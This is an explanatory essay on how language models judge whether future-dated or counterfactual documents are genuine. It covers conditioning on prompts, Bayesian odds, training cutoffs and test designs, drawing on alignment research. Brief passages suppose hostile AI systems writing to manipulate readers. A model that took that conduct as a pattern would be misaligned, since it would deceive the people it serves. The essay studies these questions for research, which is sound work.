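# Why Language Models Read Future-Dated and Counterfactual Documents as Fiction, and How to Frame Them as Genuine Records

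## How a language model can read a document dated 2035

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words come next in a text. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, all written before training ended. If someone gives the model a document dated several years later, or an account of something that never happened, the model will still continue it. It may treat the document as a real record from the time and place in its header, or as science fiction, a forecast, a joke or an exam question. A person who wants the model's best estimate of what a real document from that world would contain needs the model to treat the text as a real record, but it may not do so.

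The opening of a research article shows the problem. The article is an invention, as are its findings:

> **Sodium-ion cells that keep 90% of their capacity after 30,000 cycles at 45 °C**
>
> Received 12 February 2035. Accepted 3 May 2035.
>
> *Abstract.* Grid operators replace their batteries mostly because heat wears out the cells. We report a sodium-ion cell that lasts. The gain comes from

The text stops just before the part a battery engineer would want. The six continuations below illustrate how a model might go on, but no model generated them.

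| Reading | Who wrote the text | How it might go on |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine record | Battery researchers in 2035 | "an electrolyte salt that rebuilds the film on the anode during each rest. We cycled 48 cells from February 2028 to December 2034, at two hours per cycle." |
| Story | A novelist of the 2020s | "a step we left out of the methods. Ilse read the sentence again, deleted it, and went to see who was at the laboratory door." |
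| Present-day forecast | A journalist of the 2020s, imagining 2035 | "new materials that AI helped to find. Today's sodium-ion cells wear out far sooner, but experts expect rapid progress over the coming decade." |
| Parody | A bored researcher on April 1st | "our decision to stop counting after the fire. Reviewer 2 asked for a control cell. We sent him ours, still burning." |
| Misdated article | Battery researchers in 2025, with a typing error in the header | "a thin alumina coating on the cathode. We ran the cells for 900 cycles and extrapolated to 30,000." |
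| Test item | An examiner, or someone evaluating a model | "________. Question 4: Which single measurement would best test the authors' claim?" |

In a *genuine reading*, the model continues the document as a real record from the time and place it claims. In a *fiction reading*, the model continues it as something invented, such as the story, the forecast, the parody or the test item. The misdated article fits neither label because it is a real record with the wrong date. It is the hardest to tell from the genuine article, since both read like ordinary battery papers. But the genuine article's team had time to run 30,000 cycles, which take almost seven years at two hours each, while the 2025 team ran 900 and extrapolated.

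*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses several of these readings. Its example of an ambiguous title is "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could belong to an April Fools' post or a serious request. It also gives the example of video footage that subtly breaks the laws of physics, which may pass for a scene from an animated film. The test reading is a separate concern because the web already contains many prompts that people wrote for language models. A sufficiently strange document can therefore be more likely to come from someone testing a model than from the events it describes.

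### The prompt as evidence about its own origin

Hubinger and colleagues treat a language model as a *predictor*, a system that estimates what text would come next, given the text so far. This description best fits a *base model*, which developers have trained only to continue text. A *chat model* is a base model that developers have trained further to answer users as an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a chat model still works largely by prediction. On their account, it estimates what the assistant in a dialogue with a user would write next. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, a chat model that receives the battery abstract must estimate both where the abstract came from and what a helpful assistant would do in response.

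*Conditioning* means giving a predictor some text as evidence and taking its estimate of what follows. The term comes from probability theory, where the probability of rain given dark clouds differs from the probability of rain on any day. For a language model, the prompt is the evidence, and it bears on many things the model can't see directly, such as who wrote the text, when, for whom, and whether they meant it. Hubinger and colleagues describe the model as reasoning backwards from the text to the situations most likely to have produced it, and then forwards to what those situations would produce next. This is why the six continuations diverge so early. The word after "The gain comes from" depends on whether a chemist or a novelist is writing, so the model's estimate of that word depends on its estimate of who the writer is.

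What a model infers from a document depends on what it has already learned. Suppose a model reads that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family. A model that had learned he grew up in the Bay Area would need another explanation, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest an earthquake. By the same logic, a model that has learned battery chemistry in detail may find the 2035 abstract more or less believable than a weaker model does, depending on whether the claimed result fits that chemistry.

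The model learned from the documents that reached its training data, which are a narrow sample of the world. People write things, some of their writing reaches the internet, software copies part of that, and filters discard part of the copy. Hubinger and colleagues call this process the model's *camera*. They borrowed the image from a report on a system that predicts what security cameras will show. In that report, a thief could put a screen in front of the lens, and the system would correctly predict a picture of an undisturbed diamond. A prompt can likewise give the model an article reporting a durable battery but not the battery itself, because a prompt can supply only a document.

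A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its training data holds little or no text. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a test of models on human-written puzzles, lists June 2026 as the vendor-stated cutoff for three recent models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7. For these models, the battery article is a *future-dated document*, one dated after the cutoff, in this case by almost nine years.

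A 2035 date does not by itself determine whether a model reads a document as genuine. Training documents arrive in no strict order of time, so the model has to estimate when they were collected, and it must be at least somewhat unsure when collection stopped. Developers do sometimes train a model on data up to 2021 and then train it further on data from 2022. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think much depends on which "camera" the model has learned, meaning its picture of how the world gets recorded as training data. The model can read a 2035 article as genuine only if that camera has no strict end date, however well someone writes the prompt.

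Verb tense gives some evidence of where models place the present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 base models fragments of the form "In 1998 there" and compared the probability of a past-tense verb with that of a present or future one. They took the first year for which the past tense was less probable as the model's implicit present. On average, it fell within ten months of the training cutoff. Across 351 target years, a prompt naming a different current year changed the year models gave when asked in 94.6% of cases, but brought their verb tense into line in only 1.7%.

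A statement about the current year is different from a dated document, and the 13 base models all have at most 20 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. The result still fits the present-day forecast rather well. A model can reproduce "2035" in the header and still treat 2031 as the future, while a real author in 2035 would write about it in the past tense.

### The textbook from the year 4000

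The most ambitious reason to want a model to read a future-dated document as genuine comes from AI safety research. The *alignment problem* is how to build AI systems, including ones more capable than people, that reliably do what their makers intend. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) proposed getting a solution from a language model by describing to it a world where the problem had already been solved.

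Jermyn's prompt has two parts. The first, labeled "Observations", describes a history in which humanity bans research into machine-learning capabilities in the year 2000, makes any chip with more than 10,000 transistors a controlled substance, and begins to spend 2% of its economic output on the alignment problem. These policies last for 2,000 years. People sometimes break the ban, but nobody builds a system with human-level abilities. In the year 4000 researchers publish a textbook with proofs that its methods work. Over the next century machine proof checkers verify it, and independent researchers read it and agree. The second part, labeled "Text", contains only a phrase introducing the textbook's contents, and the model is meant to write the rest.

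The ban in the history makes it likely that people wrote the book, since an AI might have written it in a world with powerful AI. The 2,000 years leave time to solve the problem even if it is very hard, and the century of checking makes it less likely that the author was overconfident. Jermyn would also sample several textbooks from slightly different histories, compare them, and run the proofs through a checker in the real world.

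The prompt is dated two thousand years in the future, and it is also a *counterfactual document*, which describes events that the model's training data contradicts. Nobody banned machine-learning research in 2000, and the training data includes a quarter-century of it. To get around this, Jermyn assumes a model that stays accurate whatever it is conditioned on and that accepts observations about the world separately from the text it continues. Existing models generally take one stream of text, in which Jermyn's history is just a few paragraphs that somebody wrote. Jermyn concedes that without the accuracy assumption, most of the exciting uses become a lot less plausible.

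Commenters on the post pressed the same point. One asked whether the prompt describes the facts of that world or only the beliefs of someone writing in it, since fallible people write nearly all text. Jermyn answered that the observations should be things a sensor could record, such as printed newspapers reporting that a laboratory has solved the problem. The commenter replied that newspapers can be wrong. Another commenter argued that if the history merely primes the model's imagination before it writes a textbook, the method is no safer than asking for the textbook directly. That objection would be right if the model read the history as fiction.

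Users with less ambitious aims have the same need. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) gives the example of a prompt that introduces the last public broadcast before an asteroid strikes the Earth. A capable predictor that treated the prompt as genuine would work out how society would have changed by then, when communications would fail, and therefore how long before impact the last broadcast would air. An emergency planner could use that information, but a predictor that read the prompt as part of a disaster film might write a moving speech instead.

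### What the fiction reading costs

The loss is easy to miss because the text still looks right. Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-003, an OpenAI GPT-3.5 model, only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote an essay whose first sentence denies that any single solution exists. They then put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, which attributes the document to the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. This time the model wrote an introduction promising a full solution, with principles for designing AI systems and a discussion of their implications, but the sample doesn't contain the solution itself.

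The new title changed the model's estimate of what kind of document it was continuing. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that they had only obtained a prediction of an article that *claims* to solve the problem, and they could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt at solving it.

The battery abstract carries the same risk, but it is harder to spot. A novelist only needs an electrolyte that sounds right, so a model predicting what a novelist would write will name a plausible compound, even if its knowledge of chemistry would support a better guess. Someone who copies that compound into a research plan may mistake it for the model's best guess.

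### Predicting the future or an altered present

A model can treat the battery as real in two ways. It can predict how the world will change by 2035 and what researchers will write then, or it can assume a *counterfactual present*, a version of today's world altered just enough to make the prompt true. Hubinger and colleagues explain why a model might assume a counterfactual present even for results that are far more likely to come later. Because the model was trained only on text from before its cutoff, it may assign more probability to someone having already found the result than to a document from the future appearing in its training data.

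Without its date line, the battery abstract can be read as coming from a counterfactual 2026 in which some laboratory has run 30,000 cycles. At two hours each, the cycles must have started around 2019, and the model can fill in that history fairly easily. With the date line, the model must also explain why a document from that present is dated 2035, and the simplest explanations are that it is fiction, a forecast, a prank or a typing error. Hubinger and colleagues note that a counterfactual present combined with a future date easily leads a model to read the document as fiction, though how strongly the odds favour fiction depends on how common each kind of document is. Their best guess in 2023, based partly on informal trials with GPT-3.5, was that models of the time mostly simulated counterfactual presents.

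They take no side on whether it is better for the model to predict the real future or an altered present. The real future may contain powerful AI systems hostile to people, so an accurate prediction of a research post from 2050 could be a prediction of what such a system would write to manipulate its readers. An altered present may not be safe either, because a full solution to alignment appearing today would be so improbable that the most likely explanation might be a hostile AI already at work.

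The choice also limits what a user can ask for, because a model confined to altered presents will predict only what someone could plausibly have done by now. That may be enough for a better battery design, but it works poorly for a textbook that would take 2,000 years to write.

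## Why fiction is often the more probable reading

A text dated later than the day it was written cannot be a genuine record from that date, so it must be a story, a forecast, a plan, a parody or an error. The web holds plenty of each. The research group AI Impacts runs a project to write plausible "future histories" of AI. Yudkowsky's *Comp Sci in 2027* satirises the near future on LessWrong, a forum that also publishes serious research on AI alignment. One commenter argued with the piece about whether intelligence brings agency, while another judged it as satire.

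Some of these inventions copy the form of a real record closely. Contributors to a LessWrong writing game wrote encyclopedia entries from the future. One entry, *English spelling*, is recognisable as fiction because it dates events "Before Fusion" and "After Fusion". Another contributor made minor edits to Wikipedia's article on same-sex marriage in the United States to turn it into an account of legal group marriage some 50 years later, including the number of states and tribal jurisdictions that recognise it. In 2008 the German computer magazine *c't* asked for covers from 2033 and received more than 100. One entrant extrapolated the price and the number of headlines from past issues.

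A model's web training data therefore contains many invented documents with future dates and no genuine ones. How strongly this suggests that a 2035 battery article is fiction depends on what else the article contains, as a short calculation shows.

### Odds and clues

The *odds* that a document is genuine are the probability that it is genuine divided by the probability that it is invented. Odds of 1 to 4 correspond to a probability of 1 in 5, or 20%. For this calculation, "invented" also covers real documents with a mistaken date. A clue's *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the clue is if the document is genuine than if it is invented. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form. With G for genuine, I for invented and c for the clue:

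$$\frac{P(G \mid c)}{P(I \mid c)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(I)} \times \frac{P(c \mid G)}{P(c \mid I)}$$

The odds after the clue equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. A clue that is equally common in fiction and genuine records has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds, however realistic it looks.

Johannes Treutlein's *Training goals for large language models* (2022) treats a language model as a probability distribution over text that can be conditioned in this normal Bayesian way. This is an idealisation, since no model carries out the calculation explicitly. But training rewards a model for matching how often each continuation follows a given text, and a model that did so perfectly would obey Bayes' rule.

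The example below uses illustrative numbers. It starts from odds of 1 to 10,000 for a document that only gives a 2035 date, then adds three clues to the battery article.

| What the prompt contains | Likelihood ratio | Odds, genuine to invented | Probability genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2035 date | none yet | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| A journal's layout, with received and accepted dates | 20 | 1 to 500 | 0.2% |
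| A past-tense account of tests between 2028 and 2034 | 5 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| Plausible citations of papers from the early 2030s | 3 | 3 to 100 | 3% |

Together, the three clues make the article 300 times more likely to be genuine, but that raises the probability to only 3%. A user who sampled 100 continuations would get about three that treat the article as real, and would have to identify them among the rest.

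A second document, a 2035 tender in which a grid operator orders the new cells and cites the article, could change these odds. If the tender comes from an independent source, it is strong evidence that the article is genuine, because two people would rarely invent the same battery separately. A likelihood ratio of 50 raises the odds from 3:100 to 3:2, a probability of 60%. But a forger who wrote the article might well have written the tender too. If the tender is only twice as probable given a genuine article as given a forged one, the odds become 6:100, a probability of about 6%.

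The second estimate is usually closer for a prompt, because everything in it reaches the model through the same channel. Hubinger and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect that conditioning on further observations will solve the problem in the long run. Their examples are seeing a textbook online on several different days, detailed analysis from other sources, and testimonials that researchers have signed cryptographically. This works if the model can treat each observation as arriving separately. They acknowledge that current models make this hard, because a user can type "New York Times" above an article but can't easily make the model observe the article at the newspaper's web address.

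The starting figure of 1 to 10,000 is a guess, but researchers can measure a model's own odds for simpler things. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) does this by asking a model whether a named mineral, river or company is real, starting its answer with "It is", and reading the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. The probability of "real" divided by the sum of the two gives the model's probability that the thing is real. This is harder to measure for a document because it has more than two possible origins.

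### The ceiling set by imitation

The table multiplies the three ratios, which assumes the clues occur independently in invented documents. But someone who takes care over the received and accepted dates will probably take care over the citations too, so the third clue may add very little once the model has seen the first two.

This limits how strongly any set of clues can favor the genuine reading. Let *m* be the share of invented documents that imitate every clue in the prompt. The probability of finding all the clues is then at least *m* in an invented document and at most 1 in a genuine one, so the combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/*m*.

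If 1% of invented documents have all the clues of a genuine one, the clues together can raise the odds that a document is genuine by a factor of at most 100. If there are also 10,000 invented documents for each genuine one, 100 of the invented ones have all the clues. A document with all the clues then has at most a 1 in 101 chance of being genuine, which is just under 1%.

The earlier figures thus depended on an unstated assumption that invented documents rarely contain these details. A probability of 3% requires that at most one invented document in 300 has all three clues, and 60% requires that at most one in 15,000 has the tender as well. With these starting odds, a genuine reading is more probable than not only if fewer than one invented document in 10,000 has all of these details.

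The ceiling matters even if thorough imitations are rare. The edited Wikipedia article on group marriage copied its tone, structure and legal detail from a real entry with little effort. A typing error takes even less effort, and a real 2025 battery paper with the wrong year in its header still has every formal mark of a real paper. If 1% of future-dated documents are misdated real ones, then *m* is at least 1% for any set of clues that concerns only form.

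Prompts written for language models, many of which are already on the web, are another source of imitations. Unlike most novelists, people who want a model to treat a document as real have a reason to copy every clue they can think of. So each trick that becomes common among prompt writers raises *m* for models trained afterwards.

A more capable model doesn't remove the ceiling, and it may detect flaws in the prompt that a weaker one would miss. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors are hard to find but easy to check. Nobody today can put those factors into a prompt, although a document from a later world might contain them. The researchers suggest leaving out anything that is impossible to fake, so that the model has to allow for all possible values. However, a document that lacks exactly the details that are hard to fake may itself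 look suspicious.

### Which clues are worth adding

A clue is worth adding if, given everything already in the prompt, a genuine document would probably contain it and a thorough imitation probably wouldn't. A journal's layout helps only at first, because it distinguishes the battery article from a short story but not from a forgery that copies the layout or a 2025 paper with a typing error.

The testing schedule in the opening example is a better clue. Its dates leave just enough time for 30,000 cycles, a detail a novelist would seldom check. The schedule also rules out the possibility that the paper was written in 2025 and misdated, since a team writing then could not report the results of tests that ended in 2034. A careful forger could still work out consistent dates, but invented papers would contain them less often than genuine ones.

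The kind of document also affects how likely it is to be genuine, even before the model considers any clues. People invent encyclopedia entries, magazine covers and announcements of great discoveries because these are fun to write and read, but few would invent a calibration log from a battery laboratory. A dull document may therefore start with a higher probability of being genuine than an exciting one.

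Extra detail can also make a document look invented. Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* advises leaving out as much as possible, since the model will fill any gap with the most probable details. Jermyn was concerned that a simulated AI would notice it was in a test, but the same reasoning applies to a document. Suppose a mistake, such as a present-day price or an explanation that no reader in 2035 would need, is 20 times more common in invented documents than in genuine ones. Its likelihood ratio of 1 to 20 cancels all the evidence that the journal layout provided.

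Jermyn's advice is compatible with Hubinger and colleagues' advice to condition on more observations. Adding a source that looks independent helps a prompt, but adding decorative detail that only gives the writer more chances to make a mistake weakens it.

### Whether a model can predict past its cutoff

The starting odds depend mostly on the model's estimate of when its training data collection stopped. Suppose, again for illustration, that a collection running until 2035 would hold 1,000 genuine documents dated 2035 for every invented one, roughly as today's collections might for a year like 2015. If the model assigned a probability of one in 10 million to the collection running that long, the odds that a document dated 2035 was genuine would be 1 to 10,000. If it assigned one in 1,000, the odds would be even. If it assigned zero, no clue could raise the odds, because zero times any ratio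 is still zero.

A language model may assign zero or near-zero probability to genuine documents from after its training cutoff. It has never had to predict one, and Hubinger and colleagues doubt that it would do so without further training. It may have learned to predict only text from before a fixed date. Even if it hasn't, when a document dated 2050 describes a discovery, the model may assign a higher probability to the discovery having been made early than to its training data containing a document from 2050, and a higher one still to someone in the present having made it up.

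Treutlein also points out in a post that if a date of 2030 is merely part of the prompt's text, nothing distinguishes a document from 2030 from one written now by somebody pretending to live then. A commenter recalled the future Wikipedia articles and asked why a model would go far outside its training data when that data already contained people pretending to be from the future. Treutlein agreed that prompting alone would probably not produce an alignment textbook from the future, at least with a model trained on human text. He thought a very powerful model might produce one if it really believed observations about the world that were separate from the text.

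Van Adrichem and colleagues found that verb tenses place a model's present close to its cutoff, which gives this side some support. But a model can estimate when its data ends and still treat some documents as written later.

In the training data, most documents dated to a given past year were written that year, and this pattern holds over decades of text. A model could extend the pattern to the years just after its cutoff and expect genuine documents from them, as a person expects next year's newspapers to exist. Finished models are also sometimes trained further on later data, which gives a model another reason to expect documents from after its first cutoff.

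It is often unclear where a model's training data ends, too. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests how recent a model's knowledge is, compared the cutoff dates that developers state, the dates that models give, and the limits it measured. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic stated January 2025, the model gave April 2024, and the test found two boundaries, in February 2023 and December 2024. If Anthropic's date is right, the training data included documents from months after the cutoff that the model gave. This evidence is limited, because a model's answer to a direct question can differ from the estimate it uses when continuing text, as van Adrichem and colleagues found for the current year.

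These arguments imply that distance from the cutoff should matter a great deal. If a model's estimate of its cutoff could be off by several months, it should give a document dated one month after that estimate a reasonable chance of being genuine. The battery article is dated almost nine years after the cutoffs of the most recent models, so the same uncertainty adds very little to its chance of being genuine.

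*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents language models trained only on Polish text from before 1918, reviews earlier work showing that models get worse at predicting text from after their training period. Making the models larger does not fix this, and further training on newer text recovers only part of the loss. These results don't show whether models read future-dated documents as fiction, because a model could accept a 2035 article as genuine and still predict its contents badly if it doesn't know what happened in the intervening years.

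Hubinger and colleagues had little direct evidence when they wrote in 2023. They dropped a planned example, in which adding a future date to a prompt improved GPT-3.5's answer, after further trials convinced them that the effect wasn't clearly real. They guessed that models mostly simulate an altered present, but wrote that this would be hard to test directly without tools for inspecting a model's internal workings.

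Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, had made almost the opposite assumption six months earlier. In a follow-up to his post about the textbook from the year 4000, he assumed that a model could predict futures consistent with its training data but not altered pasts. In his example, a model given a history in which the industrial revolution never happens might still include airplanes, because its training data is full of them. He therefore limited himself to conditioning on events after the end of the training data, such as a research note posted in 2027 about what researchers wished they had worked on five years earlier.

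The two positions are easier to reconcile given how each model was trained. In a comment on Treutlein's post, Jermyn explained that he had imagined training a model to predict tomorrow's newspaper from today's, with time stamps. Each document such a model predicts is later than the one before it, so its task is to predict the future. An ordinary language model has no such reason to expect later documents. Hubinger and colleagues think developers could probably train models to predict the future, for example by ordering the data by time or tagging each document with its date and source. Jermyn's doubt about altered pasts applies to ordinary models too, and it counts against his own prompt about the year 4000.

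### When the fiction reading is a mistake

A model predicting what follows a text in a collection like its training data is usually correct to read a 2035 article as fiction. It is also correct to read the battery abstract that way, because the abstract is invented. Assigning the abstract a high probability of being genuine would be an error, even if it helped the person who wrote the prompt.

Hubinger and colleagues describe two things a model might learn to do when it recognises that a text is a prompt. It might continue the prompt as its author would, by writing a longer prompt, or it might predict what its cameras would show if the described situation were real. A model that does the second could be almost certain that somebody made up the battery article and still give its best estimate of what a genuine one would contain. Hubinger and colleagues are quite uncertain which of the two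 a model would learn, though they think the second is at least plausible. For a user who wants that estimate, a story is a failure, even if the model has correctly guessed where the text came from.

The fiction reading is wrong when the document is real. *Puzzling-Bench* includes 254 puzzles that people posted online in May and June 2026, after the training data ended for GPT-6.1 Sol and five of the other eight models tested. Apart from their dates, nothing about these puzzles is unusual.

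A model in everyday use receives documents like these all the time, such as news reports, emails and invoices from after its cutoff. Odds that are right for the training data are badly wrong here. Suppose 99 of every 100 post-cutoff documents that users paste into a model are genuine. The correct starting odds are then 99 to 1 in favour of genuine, and a model that still uses 1 to 10,000 is wrong by a factor of nearly a million. The table's three clues multiply the odds by only 300, so the model would still treat most real news as invented.

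## How to test whether a model takes a document as genuine

An experimenter can measure the odds a model gives to a document being genuine by changing the document's date and seeing whether the model treats it differently. Hubinger and colleagues tried this informally for their January 2023 paper, and the trouble they ran into helps show what a better test needs.

### Newspaper excerpts dated 2050 and 2100

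Researchers asked GPT-3.5 to write authentic text from a future date. The model tended to write like someone living in the 2020s, and used "today" to mean its own present even when the instructions said otherwise. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal.

They also gave newspaper excerpts to text-davinci-002, the predecessor of text-davinci-003, and asked it to judge whether they were authentic. It often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even when they contained no obvious clue to their real date, such as a reference to an event in a particular year. So far, these answers are consistent with the model treating text from the future as invented.

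The model could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, though a model estimating how far its training data might reach should find 2100 less believable. It also accepted an article about the Democrats' success in the midterm elections dated to odd-numbered years, when the United States holds no midterms, and an article about snowy weather in New York dated in July. The model may be judging authenticity by something quite superficial.

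Hubinger and colleagues describe the newspaper evidence as preliminary and indirect. They "weakly believe" that GPT-3.5 takes text about the future to be fiction, and say the question needs more study. They don't report how many articles they tried or how many were rejected. Because of these trials, they dropped the future-date example from the paper. Each sample they did print was their first attempt, so they didn't pick the best of many. But one output isn't enough to distinguish the effect of a date from an accident of wording.

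A 2021 article redated to 2050 is not genuine, so a model that labels it "inauthentic" is correct. The model might reject it because its text doesn't fit the date, and might reject the same article dated 1994 for the same reason. Without testing the 1994 version, an experimenter can't tell whether the model rejects future-dated documents in particular or any document whose date doesn't match its text.

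The test also measures the model's stated opinion, while a user cares about how the model continues the document. A model could call an article dated 2035 real and then continue it as a forecast.

### The same article under many dates

Adding controls would improve the newspaper test. For a model with a 2026 cutoff, the improved test could run as follows.

1. Collect 200 short news articles from 2022 and cut anything that ties them to that year, such as prices, office-holders and named events. Local stories work well because little in them dates. Check that the model hasn't memorised them, since it would then know their real dates. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, a benchmark built from old books, ran a check of this kind by hiding obscure names in 100-word passages and asking four models to fill them in. The models got none right in 240 tries.
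2. Print each article with its true date, with the future years 2027, 2035, 2050 and 2100, and with the past years 2017, 2009, 1994 and 1944. Each past year is as far from 2022 as one of the future years. Keep the month and day the same so that winter stories stay in winter, and leave out the weekday.
3. Ask whether the article is real or invented in at least three wordings, and put "invented" before "real" in some of them.
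4. Add some articles with a planted mistake, such as snow in July. If the model accepts these as readily as the others, its verdicts measure very little, whatever they do when the date changes.
5. Use a base model, and read the probabilities it gives to "real" and "invented" as the next word.

In the last step, the experimenter only reads two probabilities, so the model doesn't need to write anything. This avoids a problem Hubinger and colleagues had with davinci, a base model, which tended to repeat itself or recite memorised passages when they set it to choose the most probable word each time. A base model also has no training in how an assistant should answer questions about authenticity. Such training could shape a chat model's verdict whether or not it takes the document as genuine.

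Suppose the model counts an article as real when "real" is the more probable word. These invented results compare the true dates with 2035:

| | Judged real when dated 2035 | Judged invented when dated 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| **Judged real with its true date** | 110 | 60 |
| **Judged invented with its true date** | 20 | 10 |

The 120 articles with the same verdict under both dates say nothing about the effect of the date. Of the other 80, 60 flipped from real to invented and 20 flipped the other way. If the date made no difference, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and about 40 would go each way. *McNemar's test*, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, measures how far the flips depart from an even split. With *b* for the flips to "invented" and *c* for the flips back:

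$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-20)^2}{60+20} = \frac{1600}{80} = 20$$

If the date had no effect, this statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 20 less than once in 100,000 experiments. The test works for any two conditions applied to the same items. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare models that answered the same questions.

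The statistic doesn't measure the size of the effect. Here the share of articles judged real fell from 85% to 65%, a large drop. But with 2,000 articles, 240 flips one way and 160 the other would give a statistic of 16 for a drop of only 4 percentage points.

A statistic of 20 for the 2035 versions also doesn't show that the model rejected them because the date was in the future. Suppose the model sees the same articles dated 2009, and 45 flip to "invented" while 15 flip the other way. The statistic is then 15, so a wrong date in the past has nearly as much effect as one in the future. The experimenter should next compare the 2035 and 2009 versions directly. If the model rejects 30 articles only in their 2035 version and 20 only in their 2009 version, the statistic is 2, which is too small to show a difference. In that case, the original statistic of 20 came mostly from the model reacting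 to wrong dates in general.

Four future years and three wordings give 12 comparisons. If the date had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one exceeded 3.84, so the experimenter should choose the main comparison in advance. Treating 200 articles in three wordings as 600 articles is also wrong, because the answers about one article tend to agree. Averaging each article's probabilities over the wordings first avoids this.

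A verdict of real or fake discards much of the information in the model's probability. An article whose probability of being real falls from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip, but one that falls from 0.99 to 0.55 doesn't. Comparing odds keeps this information. If changing the true date to 2035 lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the odds fall from 9:1 to 3:2, so the 2035 date is six times weaker as evidence that the document is genuine. Repeating this for a journal layout or a list of citations gives measured likelihood ratios to replace the guessed ones.

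Plotting the average odds against the year would also show whether the reversal between 2050 and 2100 came from one odd article. If it did, it should disappear in the average of 200 articles. If it persists, the model is responding to something about those particular years, perhaps that 2100 is a round number that appears in many serious climate projections.

### Asking "real or fictional?"

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* takes its real-or-fictional question from *Grafting* (2026), by Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues. For a named thing *e*, the score compares the two words as continuations of "It is":

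$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

If the model gives "real" a probability of 0.30 and "fictional" 0.10, the score is 0.75. The formula ignores the remaining 0.60, which belongs to other words such as "a" or "not". A model that gave the two words 0.0003 and 0.0001 would also score 0.75, so it is worth checking that the two probabilities add up to a reasonable amount before trusting the ratio.

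The published version averages the score over three wordings and three system prompts, which are the instructions that come before a conversation. All three wordings put "real" before "fictional", so a model that tends to repeat the first option, or that generally favors the word "real", would score too high on everything. To correct for this, the researchers pair each fictional thing with a real one of the same type and subtract the average score of the fictional things from the average score of the real ones. A result of 1 means the model separates them perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't separate them at all.

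The researchers used 24 pairs that matched a well-known fictional name with a real one, such as Hogwarts and Eton College, and 24 that matched a name they had made up with a real one, such as the Ondari River and the Irrawaddy River. The original version of Qwen3-8B, a small chat model, scored 0.992 on the famous fiction and 0.938 on the made-up names, which it had never seen. It gave the made-up names an average probability of only 0.008 of being real. The researchers meant the test mainly to check for side effects, because training a model on false documents can lower these scores.

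The low score for unfamiliar names matters for future-dated documents, because a battery company founded in 2030 is as unfamiliar to today's models as the made-up Quillon Dynamics. A model may well judge both to be fictional. An experimenter can test this by adding genuine names from after the model's training cutoff to the list, such as those of newly founded companies. If these score as low as the made-up names, a document full of them will look invented to the model because of the names alone.

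For whole documents, the two answers to "Is this article real or fictional?" don't cover a forecast or a misdated paper. It helps to offer more labels, such as news report, story, forecast, parody and exam question, and divide the probability of each by the sum of all their probabilities. To detect a misdated article, the experimenter can add "The author wrote this in the year" at the end and see whether the model gives 2035 or 2025 the higher probability.

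As with the named things, the scores mean little without comparison documents already known to be real or invented. Each real article needs an invented one of the same type, such as a newspaper report from a published novel. The test should separate the two before anyone uses it on a document dated 2035.

The verb-tense test of van Adrichem and colleagues can be run without asking the model about authenticity. The experimenter can add "In 2031 there" after the battery article and check whether "was" is more probable than "will". This quantifies the observation about "today". The test is demanding because the current year in a prompt rarely changes the tense.

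### Surprisal in models of the past

Researchers who train models only on old text have a different measurement of how a model responds to a future it hasn't seen. The *surprisal* of a text is the number of bits, or halvings of probability, that separate it from certainty. A text to which the model gives a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Long texts have more surprisal than short ones, and models divide text into words and word fragments differently, so researchers divide by the length in bytes. For ordinary English letters, one byte is one character. Luo and colleagues use this formula:

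$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{NLL}}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes}}$$

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a text is the negative sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each token. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits.

For *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931. They measured its surprisal on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and averaged the results by decade. Surprisal increased after the cutoff, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

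Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on text from 1700 to 1913, and tested it along with talkie and several other historical models. They took 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries and put each into a prompt requesting the model's opinion of the event. They scored only the event's description and year.

| Model | Cutoff | Bits per byte, events before cutoff | Bits per byte, events after cutoff |
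|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 |
| GPT-1900 (base) | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 |
| TypewriterLM (base) | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| talkie (base) | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2023 | 0.86 | 1.21 |

For an 80-character description, TypewriterLM's surprisal increases by about 30 bits on average, which makes a typical event after 1913 several hundred million times less probable than one before it. Llama, the modern comparison, has roughly flat surprisal across the three centuries before its own cutoff and a similar increase afterward, though only 38 events fall after that cutoff.

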